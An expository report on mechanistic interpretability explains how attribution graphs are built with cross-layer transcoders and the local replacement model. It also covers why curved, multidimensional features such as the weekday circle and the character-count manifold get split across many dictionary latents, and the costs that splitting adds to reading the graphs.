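# Multidimensional features in attribution graphs and circuit tracing

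## How attribution graphs are built and what a multidimensional feature is

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies what algorithms trained neural networks run. A researcher picks one prompt, replaces the hard-to-read parts of the model with a more readable approximation, and draws an attribution graph showing which internal quantities raised or lowered which others on the way to the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the method and applies it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. One of the paper's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has a path from the word "Digital" through units that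 promote an answer starting with D, and parallel paths for the other two letters.

Each node in an attribution graph holds a single number. This works well for a property that is present to a greater or lesser degree, such as "this text is about basketball", but poorly for some others. In several models the days of the week lie around a circle, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the number of characters in the current line of text lies along a twisting curve. Recording a position on either one takes more than one number, so the graph shows many nodes where a person would want one. Some researchers keep the single-number nodes, some group them, some train new approximations whose units have several dimensions, and some describe the geometry directly without using the graph. Judging between these approaches requires some knowledge of how the graph is built.

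### From the model to a sparse dictionary

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works within a single position, passing the vector through thousands of artificial neurons, each with a nonlinear response. An attention head carries information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides a head into two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") compares the receiving position with every position up to and including it, and produces a set of weights that add up to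 one, called the attention pattern. The OV part ("output" and "value") is a matrix that determines what the head copies once the weights are known. The construction below relies heavily on the OV part being linear, unlike the QK part.

Neurons make poor nodes. A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons (superposition) and a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A sparse dictionary is a separately trained network that rewrites the activations using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, or latent, has an encoder vector that sets how active it is and a decoder vector, which is the direction it writes. Ameisen and colleagues, like many others, call these units "features". This report uses "feature" only for a property the model represents, because problems arise when features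 and latents don't match one to one.

The most familiar sparse dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs its input activations. SAEs can show what a model represents before and after an MLP, but tracing how one leads to the other still means going through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) explores transcoders as a way around this. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, replacing the dense layer with a wide, sparsely active one, so researchers can inspect the connections between latents as weights. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

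### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Write $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the latents at that layer are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

where JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. A latent takes its input at one layer only, but it has a separate decoder for that layer and for each later one. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore sums over every latent at or before it:

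$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

CLTs write across layers because models tend to represent the same thing again in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path in which each step was another Copenhagen latent amplifying the last. The CLT merged them all into latents at the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to follow, but it may misrepresent the order of the model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other in the per-layer version, and the CLT graph hides any such interaction.

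Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for accuracy and one for sparsity:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of latent $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researcher sets. The tanh flattens out, so the loss rises little when a strongly active latent becomes stronger, and the penalty depends mainly on how many latents are active. The penalty includes the decoder norm because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

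The largest CLTs had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, a token activated 88 latents in the 18-layer model's CLT and 235 in Haiku's, with normalized reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. As a crude test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the CLT. The resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded very easy ones. That is a good result for such a large change to the model, but agreement is too low to rely on the replacement model to explain a specific output.

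### The local replacement model

For any single prompt, though, the gap can be closed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how to do this in two steps for per-layer transcoders on the open Qwen-3 models. The first step is to run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between each transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output, and add that difference back as a constant error term. The second is to hold the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization steps (which rescale the residual stream before each component reads it) at their values from this run, while keeping the OV matrices in place.

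The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and outputs exactly match the original model's on this one prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold on each latent, because transcoders have replaced the MLPs and the other nonlinear components are held constant.

An exact match in outputs does not show that the two models compute in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but drifts away from it elsewhere. They tested the graphs by switching off latents in the real model. The strength of the graph's connection from one latent to another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first on the second. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies compounded over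 further layers. The graphs are therefore good sources of hypotheses, but connections that span few layers deserve more trust than those that span many.

### Edges, and what pruning removes

Take a target latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and token position $c_t$. Its preactivation $h_t$, the value before the threshold, is the dot product of its encoder with the residual stream at that point. The residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote: token embeddings, error terms, and for each active latent its activation times its decoder vectors. Each of these contributions arrived by some chain of steps. With the attention patterns and denominators held constant, every step is linear. Either the vector stays where it is in the residual stream, or a head multiplies it by an attention weight and an OV matrix. Adding up all the possible chains gives one matrix, the Jacobian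 $J^{\blacktriangledown}$, where the triangle marks the stop-gradients that keep the frozen pieces constant. The edge from a source latent $s$ is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

which is to say: source activation, times what the source writes, carried along every linear route, times what the target responds to. Since the residual stream is a sum and a dot product distributes over sums, it follows that

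$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

apart from constant bias terms. The edges into a node account for its whole value and leave nothing over.

Suppose a latent for "Digital" has activation 4, a single head at the last token gives that word an attention weight of 0.5, and the latent's decoder, after passing through the head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 0.6 with the encoder of a "say D" latent. The edge between the two latents is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If all other edges into the "say D" latent sum to 0.9, its preactivation is 2.1, and it is active if its threshold is below 2.1. An edge counts only direct effects, so any effect "Digital" has through a third latent appears as a path of two edges.

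Besides latents, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. To find all the edges into a target node, the software runs one backward pass from that node through the local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a full graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, with latents limited to the 7,500 most influential.

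These graphs are enormous. With on the order of a hundred active latents per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $N$. The strength of all paths of any length between two nodes is then an entry of

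$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the remaining edges that carry about 98%. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the share of the behavior that the graph explains falls by only 20%. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the important input to its nodes comes from something other than error. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 70% left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

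Pruned graphs still often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and researchers usually merge similar nodes by hand into "supernodes" before interpreting the graph.

### Attention scores belong to pairs

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output and nothing else of interest, because it leaves out the important computation, which determines where the heads attend.

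Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap with QK attribution. Before the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights), a head's score for a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $\mathbf{x}_q^{T} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$. Now replace each residual stream vector by its dictionary reconstruction, a sum of activations times decoder vectors. Multiplying out gives

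$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)} \left(\mathbf{d}_i^{T} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Every term in the double sum multiplies one query-side latent by one key-side latent, so it is zero if either is inactive. The method therefore assigns attribution to pairs of latents, whereas an ordinary edge gives each source its own share. It also needs a lot of compute, because a hundred latents on each side make 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues had already foreseen this "quadratic explosion".

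A second obstacle was that explaining an edge requires knowing which attention heads carried it, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two latents. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and splits cleanly into a contribution from each head. Unlike with transcoders, however, the MLP steps are not linear, and attributions through them may hold only for the prompt being studied.

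For "Aunt Sally", the method recovered much of the missing explanation. Some heads move the information "the last token was Aunt" onto the first "Sally". Later heads, at the second "Aunt", combine a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating Sally and produced generic aunt names. With "Aunt Mary Sue" instead, they found two such matches in parallel in the same heads, one linking "Mary" to "token after Mary" and one linking aunt names to aunt names, with little interaction between them. The method does not explain how positions compete for attention. A head attends to one word partly because the others scored lower, and so far researchers have to find those inhibitory effects by inspection.

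### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Everything so far treats a feature as a direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when that is too narrow, and their definition has become the usual starting point. A $d$-dimensional feature is a function that assigns a vector of $d$ numbers to some subset of inputs. On its own this is too generous, since anyone can stack two unrelated features and call the result two-dimensional. So they exclude features that come apart. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ such that one of two things holds:

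- the parts are statistically independent, $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, for which their example is the latitude and longitude of places;
- the parts never occur together, for which their example is the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed.

A feature that passes these tests is irreducible, which is the strict meaning of "multidimensional feature." Points on a circle pass the first test because their two coordinates depend on each other under any rotation. For example, when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

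Real activations are noisy and never meet the conditions for irreducibility exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fall close to a single line, which should be small for an irreducible feature. They looked for candidates among 1,000 groups of similar SAE latents in GPT-2, and the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree in practice, and because it is a statistical property, it does not show whether the model uses the circle.

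For that they ran an intervention. In prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they fitted a linear map from the model's activations to a circle on which day number $\alpha$ sits at

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left[\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\right]$$

They then overwrote the activation with the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with the one from a prompt about the other day. When they swept over positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer followed the angle. Changing the two coordinates in the plane was therefore enough to steer the answer, although Mistral gets only 31 of the 49 weekday problems right and Llama only 29.

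Some readers took the finding as evidence against the "linear representation hypothesis", on which most dictionary methods rest. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argued that the hypothesis had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling up. Olah thinks the second is the one that matters, and a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, so the angle gives the day and the distance from the origin gives its intensity. The circle shrinks toward the origin as intensity falls. Engels and colleagues found something similar in their weekday cluster, where the leading component tracked intensity, making the full shape more like a cone than a flat ring.

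A feature manifold is the curve or surface that the activations trace as the value of a feature varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the formal version. An activation vector is a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold, and a point on one manifold has the form

$$\mathbf{m}(\theta) = \gamma(\theta)\,V + \mathbf{b}$$

The intrinsic coordinates $\theta$ give the point's position on the manifold. The function $\gamma$ maps them to a curve or surface, and the $k$ rows of $V$ span the flat subspace that contains it. The number of coordinates in $\theta$ is the intrinsic dimension, and $k$ is the embedding dimension. A feature with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has established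 that real activations satisfy the mathematical definition.

If we ignore intensity, the weekday circle has intrinsic dimension 1 (the angle) and embedding dimension 2, so some authors call it a two-dimensional feature and others a one-dimensional manifold. The two dimensions can differ by much more. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. The count is a single quantity, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a curve, and capturing 95% of its variance takes six dimensions.

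The days of the week are the standard example of a multidimensional feature, but later results cast doubt on whether positions between the days have meaning. Olah suggested continuity as a reason to prefer one multidimensional feature over several directions that happen to occur together. For example, "midnight on Tuesday" might sit between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation toward the next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift using explicit clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along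 a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved the activation toward the center along the line for one of the days, rather than into the gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is seven separate states arranged in a circle. The evidence is strong for weekdays, but they note that weekdays are already a discrete concept and that continuous concepts such as color remain untested. The states still form a circle, and the intervention results from Engels and colleagues still hold, but we can no longer assume that every point on a fitted curve means something.

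A single node in the graph can't represent the weekday circle, even though the circle has only seven points. A node carries one number, the activation of one latent, while a point on the circle takes two coordinates. An angle alone would specify the point, but an activation is a dot product with a threshold, and no dot product returns an angle. With Monday at $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives Monday the coordinates (1, 0), Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday (0.62, −0.78). A latent whose encoder points along the first axis has a preactivation of 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and its decoder can write only multiples of (1, 0), so the second coordinate is lost. Turning the latent toward Tuesday and raising its threshold makes it active on Tuesday alone. Six more such latents would cover the other days, a solution known as tiling, but the feature is then split across seven node values, none of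 which shows that Tuesday is next to Monday and far from Friday.

Edges have the same problem. Moving a day forward by two rotates its point by $\varphi = 4\pi/7$. Both coordinates of the new point depend on both coordinates of the old one; the first, for example, is $\cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$. Describing the rotation therefore takes a matrix of four numbers, but an edge has only one weight.

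## Why one curved feature becomes many nodes, and what that costs

The weekday circle needs only four latents, rather than seven. Activations can't be negative, so each of the two axes needs one latent for each direction. At almost every point, two of the four would be active, and their activations would be the point's coordinates. The same four would work for any number of points on the circle. Trained dictionaries often use more latents, each covering a stretch of the curve. The sparsity penalty depends on which latents are active for the current input and how strongly, not on how many the dictionary contains, so extra latents that are inactive on most inputs add almost nothing to it.

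### Why a sparsity penalty favors tiling

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle of radius one. They used an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the activations, and compared SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each one was active on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. The loss leveled off only once the SAE had dozens of latents on the circle.

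A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Space $n$ decoders evenly around the circle and write each point exactly as a mixture of the two nearest ones. The activations then add up, on average, to

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

With four decoders the sum is 1.27, because going along one axis and then the other is longer than going straight to the point. The extra distance shrinks with more decoders. Alternatively, the code can use only the nearest latent, which introduces some error, but this also shrinks as $n$ grows.

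| Latents on the circle | Average sum of activations, two latents active, no error | Share of squared length lost, one latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5.0% |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.6% |

The middle column matters for an L1 penalty, and eight latents achieve most of the possible reduction. The last column matters more for attribution graphs, because the penalty used to train cross-layer transcoders mainly counts active latents. With a fine enough tiling of the circle, one active latent can replace two, which lowers that penalty.

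Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the L1 result. An L1 penalty makes every activation smaller than it should be by λ. If the dictionary has only the axes, a point in the upper right of the circle is therefore reconstructed too short by λ in both coordinates, and the missing piece points along the diagonal with length √2·λ. Each small unit of activation of a latent added along the diagonal reduces the reconstruction loss by √2·λ and raises the penalty by only λ, so using that latent lowers the total loss. In $d$ dimensions the reduction along the diagonal is √d·λ, and a latent along any direction in the subspace other than the axes lowers the total loss by some amount. The proof assumes that the data fill a whole sphere evenly and that the encoder finds the best possible activations. It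 covers only L1, and Dalili and Mahdavi say that it doesn't extend to TopK SAEs, which drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest activations.

Their other theorem applies whatever the penalty. Suppose at most $k$ latents may be active for a feature whose values fill a patch of a sphere of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, and $k$ is smaller than $d$. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

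$$N \ge C\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on ε. For the circle with one active latent the exponent is 1, so cutting the worst error to a third takes about three times as many latents. For a feature that fills six dimensions with one latent active, the exponent is 5. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a set of axes is enough and the pressure disappears. The bound is less alarming for a curve like the character count, which winds through six dimensions without filling them. The number of latents needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to its length divided by ε.

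The switch at $k = d$ shows up in an experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi, who trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with known subspaces and counted the latents that made up 90% of each feature's contribution. With a limit of 64 active latents in total, an SAE used about 32 for each 16-dimensional feature. Halving the limit to 32 raised the count to 647 and worsened reconstruction. Four-dimensional features needed about 8 latents at either limit. At the limit of 64, the SAE used about two latents per dimension for both kinds of feature, one for each direction along each axis.

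*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyzes extremely wide L1 dictionaries and reaches a similar conclusion. As an L1 dictionary widens, it keeps refining its categories until each ray of data (all the points in one direction from the origin) has its own latent. A feature therefore has no natural number of latents, and the number of nodes that stand for the days of the week depends partly on how large a dictionary the researcher trained.

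### Whether tiling crowds out rarer features

Michaud and colleagues were mainly worried about the latents that tiling uses up. They treat training as a budgeting problem. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents out of a total of $N$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, and a second does nothing for it. If all features were like that, $N$ latents would find the $N$ most frequent ones. The loss on a manifold can keep falling slowly instead. Suppose it falls as $n^{-0.5}$, the manifold occurs on one token in ten, and it already has 100 latents. The 101st lowers the total loss by about 0.00005. A first latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens lowers it by at most 0.000001, so the common manifold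 gets the latent.

The number of features an SAE learns depends on two exponents. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold represented by $n$ latents falls off as $n^{-\beta}$. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to $N$, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the share of latents that represent a new feature tends to zero. In one simulation with α at 0.5 and β far below it, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. The remaining latents all represented a single manifold, the most frequent feature in the data.

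Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this position, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem. Their estimate of α, 0.5 to 0.7, is less reliable. They based it on how firing rates decline across latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes of that decline run from −0.57 to −0.74. By the paper's own formula, the slope should equal −(1+α), so α would be negative and these SAEs would be in the harmless case.

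The best evidence against the worry comes from the same paper. Every point in the circle experiment is the same distance from the origin, but real features also vary in intensity, as the cone-shaped weekday cluster did. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, the combination used for cross-layer transcoders.

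The form of the encoder probably explains the plateau. A latent with a threshold of 0.81 is active over 72 degrees of a circle of radius one, over 132 degrees of a circle of radius two, and nowhere on a circle of radius 0.5. No fixed threshold picks out the same range of angles at every intensity, so a tiling that works for strong activations fails for weak ones. Dorrell's theory and the L1 proof both assume ideal activations, so this obstacle doesn't arise there. It may not prevent tiling in TopK SAEs either, since scaling up the whole input doesn't change which latent has the largest activation.

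Real dictionaries offer only indirect evidence. Latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold densely should have nearly parallel decoders. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, few latents had a near-duplicate. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbor was above 0.97, but in the one they looked at closely, each of those neighbors was dead (it never fired in 250 million tokens). SAEs trained on the vision model InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, though some of these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. The Gemma Scope results make runaway tiling unlikely in the SAEs they checked, but they don't rule out moderate tiling, and a manifold spread over ten latents is enough to complicate a graph.

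### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues looked at how SAEs divide up particular manifolds. In their model of activations, the "additive mixture of manifolds" behind the formula for $\mathbf{m}(\theta)$, several features share the same allowance of active latents. For a manifold with embedding dimension $k$, they distinguish three outcomes:

- Capture: a fixed group of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a set tolerance, and the whole group is active at every point.
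- Shattering: many more than $k$ latents divide the manifold between them. Each responds to its own region, and two are rarely active together.
- Dilution: many more than $k$ latents are involved, and several are active at each point. The active set changes gradually along the manifold, with heavy overlap from one point to the next.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, but they affect a graph differently. In shattering, each prompt activates one or two of the latents, and different prompts activate different latents, while in dilution a single prompt activates many.

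To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from known manifolds. They made six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed the 48 manifolds in random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To score an SAE on one manifold, they kept only the few latents whose decoders best matched it and measured how much of the manifold's variance those latents reconstructed.

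The score peaked when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. With fewer active latents, unrelated manifolds shared them. With many more, redundant latents fired at each point and diluted the representation. The peak is in an odd place, because four active latents for four manifolds is one each, while the manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6. At that setting, strict capture, where the whole group is active at every point, is possible only for a line. When Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model from statistical physics to find which latents tended to fire together, the groups were cleanest with roughly 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the manifolds' dimensions better. It is safer to conclude from the benchmark that the sparsity setting changes how a manifold breaks up and that both extremes do badly.

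Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which sets the limit per batch) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The test manifolds included colors, temperatures, ages, years, days and places, each sampled from simple sentences such as "They are 40 years old." On average, reconstruction improved as more latents were allowed, leveling off only when their number was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

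Part of that gap could come from the procedure for choosing latents, which removes each chosen latent's decoder direction from what is left to explain. The latent for the opposite half of the same axis then explains nothing further, so it ranks far down the list. An SAE with the four-latent solution for a circle would also look incomplete after the first two latents chosen, and might still look incomplete after ten.

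The activation profiles are stronger evidence. Along the manifold for years, the activations of individual latents rose and fell over limited ranges that overlapped with those of their neighbors. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Months in Mistral 7B are also spread across many latents. In an SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi examined, 77 latents responded to month names, and the top 12 contributed only 28% of the activation.

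Different SAEs also divide the same curve differently. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched weakly across their SAEs, but the coordinates that the latents jointly gave to points on a particular manifold agreed closely. Two researchers using different SAEs could therefore draw graphs of the same computation whose nodes don't correspond, even though both SAEs preserve the same curve.

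All of this evidence comes from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Transcoders have similar sparsity penalties, so they probably fragment manifolds too, but they predict an MLP's output and may divide the manifolds differently. The closest evidence from attribution graphs shows a more orderly pattern than dilution. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and for most counts, two of them are active.

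### A rotation split into a hundred weights

An idealized version of that case makes the costs easy to count. Suppose a model has a feature on a circle and computes a second circular feature by rotating the first through an angle $t$, as in the weekday example. The dictionary tiles each circle with ten latents, spaced 36 degrees apart. A source latent at angle $a$ writes the direction $(\cos a, \sin a)$, and a target latent at angle $b$ reads the direction $(\cos b, \sin b)$. Write $R(t)$ for the two-by-two matrix that rotates by $t$. The weight between the two latents is

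$$w(a,b) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos b & \sin b\end{pmatrix} R(t) \begin{pmatrix}\cos a\\ \sin a\end{pmatrix} = \cos(b-a-t)$$

There are 100 of these weights, one for each pair. They form a ten-by-ten matrix of rank 2, so every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, because everything passes through a two-dimensional plane on its way from source to target. Once we know where the latents sit on their circles, the single number $t$ determines all 100 weights.

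Now take one prompt. Let $t$ be 72 degrees and put the source at 18 degrees, halfway between the latents at 0 and 36. Both are active at 0.526, which reconstructs the point exactly. The rotated point is at 90 degrees, halfway between the target latents at 72 and 108. If each target latent has a threshold of 0.81, so that it responds only within 36 degrees of its own angle, those are the two that become active. The graph has four edges:

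| | Target latent at 72° | Target latent at 108° |
|---|---|---|
| Source latent at 0° | 0.526 | 0.425 |
| Source latent at 36° | 0.425 | 0.526 |
| Sum of edges | 0.951 | 0.951 |

Each number is an activation times a weight, for example 0.526 × cos 36° = 0.425. The sums match cos 18°, which is what the target latents should receive. The graph is a correct and short record of this prompt.

Moving the source to the opposite side of the circle, at 198 degrees, gives a graph with the same four numbers on four different nodes. It shares no node or edge with the first graph. Over the full circle, 30 of the 100 weights appear as an edge at some point. The other 70 never do, because they connect latents that are never active together, but they keep the other target latents below threshold. A description that covers every prompt, including why inactive latents stay inactive, therefore needs all 100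 weights.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of problem a "complexity tax". They think a graph of single latents may accurately describe what the model computes, and that finding one automatically is already an achievement. But if the computation has further structure, a researcher who stops at the graph will understand it "in a needlessly complicated way". The tax has three parts, which behave differently in the rotation example.

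The number of nodes grows least, in proportion to the number of latents per manifold. Two features appear as four nodes on one prompt and as 20 across all prompts. Under dilution, much more of this increase appears on a single prompt.

The number of edges multiplies because every source latent can connect to every target latent. Two active latents on each side give four edges instead of one link between features, and five on each side give 25. If a dictionary has 20 latents on each circle instead of 10, the full table of weights grows from 100 entries to 400, although the computation is still one rotation.

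Splitting a curved feature into many nodes also hides structure, even when the graph is small. The four edges don't show that the model rotates anything. A model that had memorized an unrelated answer for each of ten positions could produce graphs with the same number of nodes and edges, but the two models would behave differently elsewhere on the circle. A reader who knows that the rule is a rotation can work out $t$ from one position and predict the weights at all the others, instead of examining each prompt separately as they would with only a list of edges.

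The structure can sometimes be recovered from the weights. The ten-by-ten table has rank 2 whatever order the latents are in, so a researcher who had collected the right 20 latents could detect the structure. An attribution graph includes only latents that are active on the prompt, so it doesn't contain all 20. The weights between all latents in a dictionary are also harder to read than a graph because many of the connections are just interference, as Ameisen and colleagues found. To use the geometric description, someone must first notice that the latents form a circle and find the angle of each, which makes 20 angles in addition to $t$. That effort is worthwhile for a manifold that appears in many circuits, but not for one that appears only once.

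### Three attention heads

The number of edges grows even more for attention, because QK attribution already works with pairs of latents. Suppose a head compares a circular feature at the query position with another at the key position and scores highest when they differ by an angle $t$. With ten latents on each circle, the weight for a pair is again $\cos(b-a-t)$, where $b$ is now the query latent's angle and $a$ is the key latent's. One head has 100 possible pairs, of which about four are active for a given query and key.

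One such head isn't enough to measure a difference. If its preferred difference is 0 degrees, it gives the same score, 0.87, to differences of +30 and −30 degrees. Adding heads that prefer 40 and 80 degrees settles the matter:

| True difference | Head preferring 0° | Head preferring 40° | Head preferring 80° |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30° | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| −30° | 0.87 | 0.34 | −0.34 |

Haiku does something similar when it compares the character count with the line width, using sets of about three heads, each with a different offset. Three numbers describe the idealized version of this mechanism, but QK attribution uses 300 pair weights. On a single prompt, about 12 terms are active for each key position, or about 60 if the key could be any of five earlier line breaks.

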